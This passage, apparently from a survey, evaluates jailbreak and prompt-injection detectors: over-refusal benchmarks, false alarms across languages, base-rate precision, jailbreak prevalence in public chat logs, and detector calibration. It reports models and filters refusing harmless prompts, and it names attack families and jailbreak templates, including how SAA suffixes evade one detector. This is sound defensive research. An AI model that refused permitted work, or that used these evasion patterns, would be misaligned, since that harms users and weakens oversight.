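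### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Pseudo-malicious prompts, which are safe but resemble unsafe ones, are the hardest test of this. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten examples, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others apply a violent verb to a harmless target, such as weeds in a garden, or place a crime inside a video game. The paper also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made with as few changes as possible, such as replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". These help identify models that do well on the safe prompts only because they never refuse anything.

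Röttger and colleagues designed the test for models rather than filters. One version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. The researchers attributed this to "lexical overfitting", or too much sensitivity to particular words. The test soon became easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of the 250 safe prompts properly.

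Cui and colleagues therefore automated the process. They had an LLM with few safety restrictions write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrite every request as five harmless prompts that a model might still refuse. A question about killing someone could become a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other LLMs voted on whether each result was safe. The final collection has 80,000 prompts, plus a harder set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

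The vote isn't perfect. In a check against expert labels, it passed 16% of harmful prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are harmful, the share of harmful prompts among those that pass is

(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 16/880 ≈ 1.8%

Cui and colleagues put the actual share of harmful candidates below 10%, so the error should be smaller than this. The error matters little for a detector that flags a third of the prompts, but it matters for one that flags 2%, because some of its apparent false alarms may be harmful prompts.

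Zhang and colleagues used OR-Bench to test eight detectors. They set the thresholds for an FPR of about 5% on ordinary instructions and then replaced these with pseudo-malicious prompts. The attacks were GCG jailbreaks. They also retrained the older detectors with pseudo-malicious prompts labelled as harmless. Five of the detectors show the range of results:

| Detector | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged after retraining | Jailbreaks flagged after retraining |
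|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 55% | 99% | 26% | 99% |
| HSF | 32% | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| GradCuff | 12% | 90% | 8% | 85% |
| SaP | 3% | 73% | 1% | 41% |
| MTK | 2% | 95% | not tested | not tested |

SelfDefend uses a second LLM to judge the prompt, so it can read meaning, yet it had by far the most false alarms. A detector can evidently understand a question about shoplifting and still misjudge it. HSF, a supervised classifier on the last layer's hidden states, did poorly on both false alarms and missed jailbreaks, so access to hidden states isn't enough either. Retraining reduced the false alarms of all four older detectors in the table, but three of them then caught fewer jailbreaks.

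MTK's 2% is impressive but probably optimistic, because the pseudo-malicious prompts in its reference bank come from OR-Bench, the same collection that supplied the test. Shire and Kim found that this kind of preparation may not carry over to prompts from elsewhere. They studied detectors of prompt injection, a related attack that uses text written to override an application's instructions. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on look-alikes they had curated, but the FPR on security-related prompts from public collections remained far above their target of 10%. One detector flagged about a third of those prompts, even though its F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) was above 0.98 on its standard test. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, but it may be close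 to the rate a security professional would see.

### Who bears the false alarms

Harmless prompts that look unusual come disproportionately from certain groups of users, because a detector learns what is normal mainly from the languages, dialects and subjects that dominate its data. A single threshold can therefore give some groups far more false alarms than others, even when the overall false positive rate (FPR) is low. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless prompts are in languages that are rare in the detector's training data, and the detector flags 40% of them. These prompts alone add 0.8 percentage points to the overall FPR. If the operator holds that rate at 1%, the detector flags only about 0.2% of other harmless prompts, so prompts in the rarer languages are flagged about 200 times as often.

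Researchers have measured differences of this kind, mostly in classifiers and LLM-based filters rather than anomaly detectors. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hate-speech classifiers were up to two times more likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests the safety filters of image generators on English dialects. One text filter blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often in Chicano English than in standard American English, although another safety method remained robust on harmless prompts.

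In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards, most of them LLMs, that check each action an AI agent is about to take. To isolate the effect of language, they translated only the user's request and kept everything else, including the action, identical. One mid-sized guard blocked 5 percentage points more safe actions when the request was in Amharic and 4.7 points more when it was in German. A smaller guard instead missed more attacks, with detection down 7.4 points in Amharic. Among guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, verdicts tended to change more often in rarer languages. The most capable models shifted by at most about one point. Better comprehension of the request's language therefore seems to reduce the problem, although the steadiest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when it didn't see the request.

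False alarms can come with other harms, such as poor answers and weaker protection in some languages. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused nearly half of harmless prompts in a test covering English and six African languages. English and the African languages differed more clearly in off-target or incoherent answers than in refusals. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. In one system, the same language had both the most over-flagging and the least protection. More capable systems better distinguished harmful from harmless messages in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

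Hidden states might allow a fairer detector. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts can still be told apart from a model's hidden states in languages with little training data, even where the model fails to refuse. But a detector's scores shift between languages, and the signal tends to be weaker in rarer ones. A threshold chosen on English prompts would then be wrong for other languages, even if the detector ranked prompts well within each language. Separate thresholds could correct some of this if the operator has enough harmless prompts in each language and can recognise dialects and mixed languages.

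The operator would also have to measure missed attacks separately for each language. Sabadin and colleagues point out that a filter that recognises very little in a language may also flag very little, so if the operator reports only false positives, the language the system handles worst can look the most fairly treated.

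## How rare attacks make most alarms false

An anomaly detector that catches many attacks will also flag some harmless prompts because they look unusual. Whether most of its alarms are real depends partly on the share of all inputs that are attacks, which the developer doesn't control. This share is called the base rate, or prevalence, and is written π.

### From error rates to precision

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is P(attack | alarm) in symbols, where the bar means "given". Tests of a detector measure the reverse, P(alarm | attack), which is the true positive rate (TPR), and P(alarm | harmless), which is the false positive rate (FPR). Bayes' theorem connects the two directions:

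P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) · P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm)

An alarm can arise in two ways. Either the input is an attack and the detector flags it, with probability π·TPR, or the input is harmless and the detector flags it anyway, with probability (1 − π)·FPR. The sum of the two is P(alarm), so

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Axelsson explains the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill (99 out of 10,098). People who guess a much higher number have usually committed the fallacy by ignoring how rare the disease is.

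The term "false alarm rate" makes the mistake easier because people use it for two quantities. One is the FPR, P(alarm | harmless), which is 1% for the medical test. The other is the share of alarms that are false, P(harmless | alarm), which is 99%. Even Axelsson, who defines the term as the FPR, uses it for the share of alarms that are false when he discusses how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. A vendor who advertises a false alarm rate of 1% usually means the FPR, but a customer could conclude that 99 alarms in 100 will be real.

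Another way to write the formula separates the detector's contribution from that of the base rate:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the detector is to flag an attack than a harmless input. At 50% precision, the left side is 1, so the likelihood ratio must equal the number of harmless inputs per attack. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this to tools that predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. If 3% of defendants do, there are about 32 who don't for each one who does, so a "high-risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time.

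### Axelsson's computer network

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and a couple of dozen users. Each day, its computers write about a million audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the share of records that belong to an attack is π = 20/1,000,000 = 0.00002. The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties.

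Suppose that the detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000. Its precision is

0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 66%

With a more realistic TPR of 0.7, precision falls only to 58%. The FPR has a much larger effect: if it rises to 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even when the detector catches every attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows this more simply by counting alarms. A million records a day make 100,000 events of ten records each, so an FPR of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day, compared with at most two real ones.

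Axelsson thought that a security officer who received a hundred alarms a day would soon stop taking them seriously, because nearly all of them would be false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. For the same reason, burglars have long preferred to get past alarm systems during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one.

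Rare attacks also make the absence of an alarm look more reassuring than it is. At this site, 99.998% of events are harmless, so an event that raises no alarm has at least that chance of being harmless, however poor the detector. Finding that nearly everything the filter passed was harmless is therefore very little evidence that the filter works.

Axelsson then asked whether real detectors came close to an FPR of 1 in 100,000 with a TPR of 0.7, using the most favourable published figures for each detector from three studies. The anomaly detectors all had FPRs at least ten times too high. Three other systems came close to the target. One was the best signature detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the other two had learned patterns in the requests that programs make to the operating system. Those two overlap with anomaly detectors, because their researchers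 also wanted to recognise departures from normal behaviour. For the detectors with FPRs 10 to 1,000 times the target, he estimated that between 1 alarm in 10 and 1 in 1,000 would be real.

In 1999 he had doubted that even signature detectors, which apply fixed rules about forbidden behaviour, could reach the target, so the newer results made him somewhat more optimistic about them. But he distrusted the DARPA test. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks the developers hadn't seen. The harmless background traffic also stayed much the same, which would make false alarms look rarer than they would be on a live network.

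Axelsson acknowledged that his numbers were guesses. He assumed one kind of intrusion and a fixed unit of ten records, although some intrusions leave far longer traces. His calculation may be too pessimistic for an impostor who uses a stolen account for weeks and can be detected at many points. The anomaly results came from a single study of fairly simple statistical methods. He concluded that proving that intrusion detectors couldn't meet the standard would take as much further work as proving that they could.

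### A chatbot with ten million prompts a day

The formula works in the same way for prompts. Take a chatbot that receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter with a TPR of 0.9. The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks, and the number of false alarms depends on its FPR:

| FPR | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 499,950 | 0.18% |
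| 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must also number 900. The FPR would then have to be

FPR = π·TPR / (1 − π) = 0.0001 × 0.9 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.009%

or about 1 harmless prompt in 11,000. A better TPR barely helps, because a filter that caught every attack could still have an FPR of only 0.01%. The stricter of the two FPRs at which Tehabsim and colleagues test prompt detectors, 1%, is more than 100 times too high for this goal, and some detectors exceed even their intended FPR on real users' prompts.

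It is also hard to show that a filter has such a low FPR. If a developer tests it on 10,000 harmless prompts, an FPR of 0.009% would produce about one false alarm on average, and might produce none by chance. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), who describe Cisco's system for protecting customers' language models in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, also warn that labelling errors must be rarer than the FPR the developer wants to achieve. In the example, if the developer treated a sample of live traffic as entirely harmless because attacks are so rare, the filter would flag about 0.018% of it. Half of the flagged prompts would be real attacks, so the developer would overestimate the FPR by a factor of two.

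Published test results rarely show how low precision would be in use. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the filter with an FPR of 5% has a precision of 95%, compared with 0.18% on the chatbot's traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked AI agents in records of the agents' actions. In test sets that mixed attacks with normal activity, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share.

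They then calculated precision at lower attack rates for their own detectors. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each real one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. The base rate alone is therefore not enough to predict precision, because the FPR also depends on what harmless users are doing.

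Shire and Kim made a similar calculation for detectors of prompt injection. Their best fine-tuned model had a precision of 89% when 1 input in 10 was an injection, 43% at 1 in 100 and 7% at 1 in 1,000. All three figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 75. At the chatbot's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector's precision would be about 0.7% if its error rates were the same on the chatbot's traffic.

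### How common jailbreak prompts are

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 was an assumption, and the true figure depends first on what counts as an attack. A provider could count every attempt to jailbreak the model, only the successful ones, or only those in which somebody obtained seriously harmful help. These counts can differ a lot, since a well-trained model refuses many attempts and many successful jailbreaks only make a chatbot swear or write erotica. Even careful labels can mix the definitions. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked a public collection called ToxicChat and attributed part of the disagreement over its labels to refused jailbreak attempts, where the prompt is an attack but the conversation as a whole did no harm.

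*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also provides one of the most direct measurements of jailbreak attempts. It covers 10,166 opening prompts that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of these, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks, meaning that the user was trying to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. Four researchers labelled the prompts, but to save work they let an automatic tool clear those it rated as least toxic, so they could have missed a jailbreak written in very polite language. The sample also excludes later messages in each conversation, and nearly all of it is in English.

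The share also changes with the unit, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, make it possible to see. They offered free access to OpenAI's chat models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, and counted how often users pasted in seven jailbreak templates that were circulating online. The table combines their counts, treating each use of a template as one prompt:

| What counts | Number | Total | Share |
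|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with one of the seven templates | 9,845 | 2,639,415 prompts | 0.37% |
| Those that drew a toxic answer | about 5,100 | 2,639,415 prompts | 0.19% |
| Users who tried one of the templates | at most 1,297 | 204,736 internet addresses | at most 0.63% |

The number of users is an upper limit because some people may have tried several templates. A few users made many of the attempts. The most common template, Narotica, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. An operator who counts accounts instead of prompts would see a different base rate and need a different FPR, because each additional prompt raises the chance that the filter will flag a harmless account by mistake.

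All these shares underestimate jailbreaks on WildChat because they count only seven well-known templates. But they probably overestimate the base rate that matters to a provider worried about weapons, because most people who used these templates seem to have wanted sexual content. Several of the templates have names such as NsfwGPT and EroticaChan. OpenAI's moderation tool also flagged 6% of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, and 89% of those were sexual.

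WildChat didn't require an account, and the Vicuna demonstration was also anonymous. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which describes a tool for finding jailbreaks in such logs, notes that anonymity typically makes jailbreak attempts more common than on commercial services. The logs are also two to three years old, and the models and popular jailbreaks have changed since. They are weak evidence about a large commercial chatbot today, and one can reasonably infer only that attempts might be much rarer than 1 in 100 there.

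Providers have better data but publish little of it. One of the few detailed disclosures concerns contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 of them exchanged some 133 million messages with models whose filters against biological weapons were switched off. When Anthropic discovered this, it had another model scan all the contractors' messages. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or people paid to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

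This is roughly 1 flagged transcript for every 2 million exchanges, and there may have been no real case. But paid contractors have less reason than the public to seek dangerous information, and they didn't need to bypass the filters, which were off. The figure therefore suggests how rare one type of serious misuse can be, but it is almost no evidence of how common jailbreak attempts are.

The number of alarms can't easily fill the gap. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an early figure from Anthropic, that Fable 5's filters sent fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model. This includes both real and false alarms, so attacks could be anywhere from nearly absent to a few percent of sessions. In principle, an operator who knows both error rates could work out the base rate from the share *a* of prompts that the filter flags:

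π = (*a* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the chatbot example with an FPR of 1%, the filter flags 1.0089% of prompts. If the operator thought the FPR was 0.99%, the formula would give a base rate of 0.021%, about twice the true rate. If the operator thought it was 1.01%, the formula would give a negative number. Attacks are so rare in this example that an error of 0.01 percentage points in the FPR is larger than the 0.0089 points they add to the share of prompts flagged.

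Some attacks are also spread across several prompts or conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system for studying how people use Claude without reading individual chats, and reports that the system uncovered coordinated misuse that was invisible in any one conversation. A base rate per prompt would not count such a campaign.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) deals with the same uncertainty in tools against fraud, and recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. For a prompt filter with a TPR of 0.9, the range could look like this:

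| Base rate | Precision at FPR 1% | Precision at FPR 0.05% | FPR needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75% (Vicuna demonstration) | 62% | 97% | 1.6% |
| 0.37% (seven templates in WildChat) | 25% | 87% | 0.33% |
| 0.01% (the chatbot example) | 0.9% | 15% | 0.009% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.009% | 0.2% | 0.00009% |

On a service like the Vicuna demonstration, most alarms from a filter with a 1% false positive rate would be real. The base-rate problem Axelsson described becomes severe only when attacks are much rarer than in the public logs, or when the operator wants to find only the few that could do serious harm. Both conditions seem likely for a large commercial service, but no public data show how rare such attacks are.

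### When low precision is acceptable

The main objection to this argument is that a prompt filter may not need high precision if it only blocks prompts and nobody has to investigate its alarms. Many wrong blocks may be acceptable for each attack stopped if a wrong block makes a user spend half a minute rephrasing and a missed attack could help someone make a weapon.

Decision theory makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that a particular prompt is an attack, given its score. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrong block, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. If a missed attack is *R* times as costly as a wrong block, blocking is cheaper when

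*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

For *R* = 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%, so it can make sense to block a prompt that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

In the chatbot example, even the filter with an FPR of 5% has a precision of 0.18%, so it's better than no filter. But this doesn't mean that 5% is the best setting. The next table applies the error rates of the invented detector from the first section to the chatbot's traffic, with a wrong block costing 1 unit and a missed attack 1,000:

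| Threshold | Attacks missed | Wrong blocks | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 1,999,800 | 0.05% | 2,019,800 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 499,950 | 0.18% | 599,950 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 99,990 | 0.6% | 499,990 |
| 0.95 | 750 | 9,999 | 2.4% | 759,999 |
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | – | 1,000,000 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.80, where more than 99% of alarms are false. Lowering it to 0.50 would catch 300 more attacks but wrongly block about 400,000 more prompts. Only 0.075% of the added alarms would be real, which is below the 0.1% limit, even though the average over all alarms at 0.50 is above that limit. The operator should therefore look at the alarms that a change would add or remove, not only overall precision. At the lowest threshold, the filter costs twice as much as having no filter.

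Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it released Fable 5. It knew that blocking almost all biology questions would frustrate many legitimate users, but says it accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. The same reasoning applies to an anomaly detector. In a later description of its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic calls the harmless requests it deliberately blocks a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

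The weak point of the argument is *R*, which nobody knows and which varies between jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If each level were five times worse, a level 4 jailbreak would be 125 times as harmful as a level 1 jailbreak. A filter that makes sense against level 4 jailbreaks could do more harm than good against level 1 jailbreaks. A missed attack also does no harm if the model refuses it anyway. Suppose that only 60% of missed attacks would succeed. An average miss would then do 600 units of harm instead of 1,000, and the limit for blocking would rise from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

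Wrong blocks can also do more harm than they seem to. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that after an alarm, a weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Some alarms come from a web page or file that the model read rather than the user's prompt, so rephrasing may not help. In a few categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for a request even if the filter stops it before any answer. The company says that this disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters, and that these categories have the fewest false positives. If the same users receive most of the wrong blocks, as can happen with speakers of rarer languages, the harm to them may be much greater than the sum of many small annoyances.

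For a filter that only blocks, the FPR describes the harm to ordinary users better than precision does. Someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day to a filter with an FPR of 1% can expect a wrong block about every five days, whether attacks are 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in a million. If attacks doubled, precision would nearly double, but that user would be wrongly blocked just as often. The base rate still matters to the operator because it determines how many attacks the filter stops for each harmless prompt it blocks.

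Precision matters most when people have to investigate the alarms. At an FPR of 1%, the chatbot's filter raises 100,890 alarms a day. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each and works eight hours, the operator needs about 420 reviewers. Each would read 240 prompts a day, of which about two would be attacks, and might well become as inattentive as Axelsson's security officer. Low precision is less of a problem when there are few alarms. Anthropic's staff could easily read 62 transcripts, even though none was clearly concerning. A program can also do the first reading. In another investigation, Anthropic scanned about 481 million internal transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which were too many for any team of people to read. The review found the four security incidents that the company already knew of, about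 1 in 2.3 million of the flagged transcripts.

Penalties require much more certainty. If wrongly closing an account is ten times as bad as leaving an attacker's account open, then under the same rule an operator should close it only when the probability of an attack is above 10/11, or about 91%. A filter in the chatbot example would need an FPR of about 0.0009% for its alarms to reach that level on average. At an FPR of 0.009%, a user who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, if each prompt carried the same independent risk. An operator who closed accounts after a single alarm would eventually punish a large share of its most active customers, so the operator would need further evidence, such as a second check or a pattern over many prompts.

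## False alarm rates on test sets and on real traffic

On a chatbot where 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter's false positive rate (FPR) must be about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be real. Researchers seldom test prompt detectors at rates that low. Many report mainly AUROC, and those who fix an FPR usually choose 5% or 1%. They also tend to measure the FPR on curated collections of harmless prompts, so it may not hold on a live service.

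### Five detectors on four models

Tehabsim and colleagues tested both problems on jailbreak prompts. They compared a windowed perplexity filter with four detectors that use a model's internal signals. MTK flags a prompt if its harmless and harmful neighbours rank in an unusual pattern across the layers. The linear probe is a simple supervised classifier, trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts to separate the hidden states of harmless and openly harmful prompts. HiddenDetect checks the hidden states for signs of refusal. GradSafe calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make it more likely to comply, and compares that change with the changes for known safe and unsafe prompts. Only MTK and the perplexity filter are anomaly detectors, so the test also compares anomaly detection with its alternatives.

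The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The attacks came from twelve families, most with 19 to 500 prompts each. They included appended suffixes (GCG and SAA), translation into Zulu, requests split into pieces (DrAttack), hand-written jailbreaks from the internet, and several methods in which a second LLM rewrites the request.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold twice. The curated setting used 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and the other used about 1,000 real users' prompts from ToxicChat, a log of the Vicuna demo. They then measured the false positive rate on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and on 500 from WildChat.

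### Thresholds set on curated prompts

A threshold that flags 5% of Dolly prompts flagged far more of the real ones. The table gives the share of harmless ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
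| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's FPR was 2.3 to 5.4 times its 5% target. On the chatbot with 10 million prompts a day, the highest rate, 27.2%, would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day instead of 500,000. Most of the FPRs in the table are also above roughly 9%, the most that chance could explain. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model also had FPRs above 5%.

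Unlabelled jailbreaks among the real prompts, which a detector would be right to flag, don't explain the gap in false alarm rates. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed the WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak markers, the rates barely changed. The small size of the Dolly set doesn't explain the gap either. MTK had a lower FPR on real prompts when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat than when calibrated on Dolly. Thresholds also transferred better, though not perfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

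The main cause seems to be that these detectors score Dolly prompts as unusually normal. Dolly prompts are tidy, self-contained instructions, whereas real users paste in fragments, switch language and make typing errors. MTK and the linear probe have a further problem because some of their reference prompts came from Dolly. The calibration set excludes those prompts, but the rest of Dolly resembles them and gets low scores, which lowers the threshold.

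The low threshold also makes the detectors look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, MTK caught 39 of 42 GCG prompts with the Dolly threshold, close to the 95% its developers reported, but 18 with the ToxicChat threshold. Its average detection rate over all twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Zhang and colleagues also used ToxicChat prompts in their main evaluation of MTK, but their released code does not include the step that sets the threshold, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not repeat that step exactly.

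Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found similar differences between collections with another probe, on Llama-3.1-8B. He trained it on a mixture of jailbreaks, other attacks and harmless text, each time leaving out one collection and testing on it. At the same cut-off of 0.5, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts but 17.4% of Enron emails. A classifier could tell from the hidden states which collection a prompt came from 89% of the time, so a detector can learn the style of a collection instead of the difference between attacks and harmless prompts. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the test data came from the same collections as the training data, but 0.912 on collections it had not seen.

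The problem also affects detectors that don't use internal signals. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three text classifiers for prompt injection, using fixed thresholds that had been set for an FPR of 1% on one set of harmless prompts. The classifiers flagged between 13% and 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections, and between 3% and 40% of ordinary emails and tables. The prompts with trigger words are deliberately difficult, but emails and tables are normal input for such a classifier.

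### Detection at a 1% false alarm rate

An operator can correct the FPR by calibrating on real prompts, but then has to accept that the detector catches fewer attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues did this for each detector, aiming for 5% and then 1%. The ranges below cover the four models, and each figure behind them is an average over the twelve attack families:

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 5% target | Attacks caught at a 1% target |
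|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 12–25% | 9–17% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the linear probe on Llama-3 did best, catching 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest AUROC on that model, 0.962 against the probe's 0.938, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. A developer who chose between them by AUROC would have picked the detector that missed more attacks. If attacks came equally from all twelve families, the probe would stop about 416 of the 1,000 daily attacks on the chatbot and raise roughly 100,000 false alarms a day.

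Results for models that also accept images are similar. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), most existing detectors caught very few jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%, often close to none. GradSafe and HiddenDetect did moderately well, but their results depended heavily on the model and the attack.

#### How a high AUROC can hide a near-total failure

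The averages don't show that a detector can miss some attack families almost completely. For SAA on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918, yet at the 5% target it caught only 1 of 500 prompts, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.002.

Both numbers are correct. An AUROC of 0.918 means that an SAA prompt scores higher than a harmless prompt 91.8% of the time. But the threshold flagged only 3.2% of the harmless test prompts, so an attack had to score higher than about 96.8% of them to raise an alarm. The SAA prompts clustered just below the threshold, so they scored higher than most harmless prompts without raising an alarm.

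In the extreme case where every attack in a family has the same score, the AUROC is the share of harmless prompts that score lower. With an AUROC of 0.918, the other 8.2% of harmless prompts score higher than all the attacks, so the detector catches none of the attacks at any FPR below 8.2% and all of them at any FPR above it.

SAA prompts get nearly the same score because they share a template and differ mainly in the suffix. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of them at a measured FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would have given a TPR of about 55% at an FPR of 3.2%. Many readers may expect this pattern when they see a high AUROC.

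A slightly lower threshold would fix the Llama-2 result for that family, but it would also flag another 2.2% of harmless prompts. That increase alone is too much for an operator who can accept only 1%. At the 1% target, MTK caught no SAA prompts on either Llama model.

Other families of prompts show the same problem as SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20% at the 5% target, and found at least one in 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model. Without SAA, the count fell to 9, and prompts in Zulu accounted for 8 of those. Some other failures were simpler. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama-3, so it rated nearly all those attacks as less suspicious than harmless prompts, and no reasonable threshold could have helped.

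Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap in a different task, predicting whether an AI agent would follow instructions planted in the data it reads. One detector had an AUROC of 0.922, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The sample is small, and the figure can't be compared directly with those for single prompts because the test counted several attempts at the same task as one case.

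#### What perplexity catches

The windowed perplexity filter had nearly the opposite pattern. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral it caught every SAA prompt, even at the 1% target, because the suffixes are badly written. On Vicuna it caught 25%. But it did poorly on most fluent attacks, and its average AUROC was never above 0.6. SAA raised its average detection rate a lot. Across the other eleven families, the filter caught an average of only about 4% to 10% of attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral at the 1% target.

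The gibberish suffix makes a prompt easier for a perplexity filter to catch, but it can hide the prompt from MTK, which scores hidden states. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on the 850 SAA prompts they had built from different harmful requests. On Llama-3, it caught 0.7% of the prompts with the suffix and 96.9% after they removed the suffix and kept the rest of the template. The suffix therefore moves the prompts' hidden states into a region that MTK treats as normal. On Mistral, MTK caught nearly all the prompts with or without the suffix, so the effect depends on the model.

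A defender could run both detectors and block a prompt if either raises an alarm. On Llama-3, the linear probe caught no SAA prompts at the 1% target and the perplexity filter caught them all, so together they would catch at least half of the attacks on average. Their combined FPR in the test would be at most 1.4%, the sum of the two measured rates. The combination catches more attacks than either detector alone but still misses many.

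### Results that depend on the reference prompts

Some of the gaps in coverage come from the reference prompts that the detector compares new prompts with. Replacing a quarter of MTK's harmful reference prompts with ones shaped like SAA let it catch SAA on Llama-3, but sharply reduced its detection of other attacks on Mistral. The tradeoff was milder on the other two models. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 4% to 71%, while the average for the other eleven attack families fell from 61% to 56%. On Vicuna, detection of SAA rose from 1% to 100%, while the average for the others fell from 56% to 49%.

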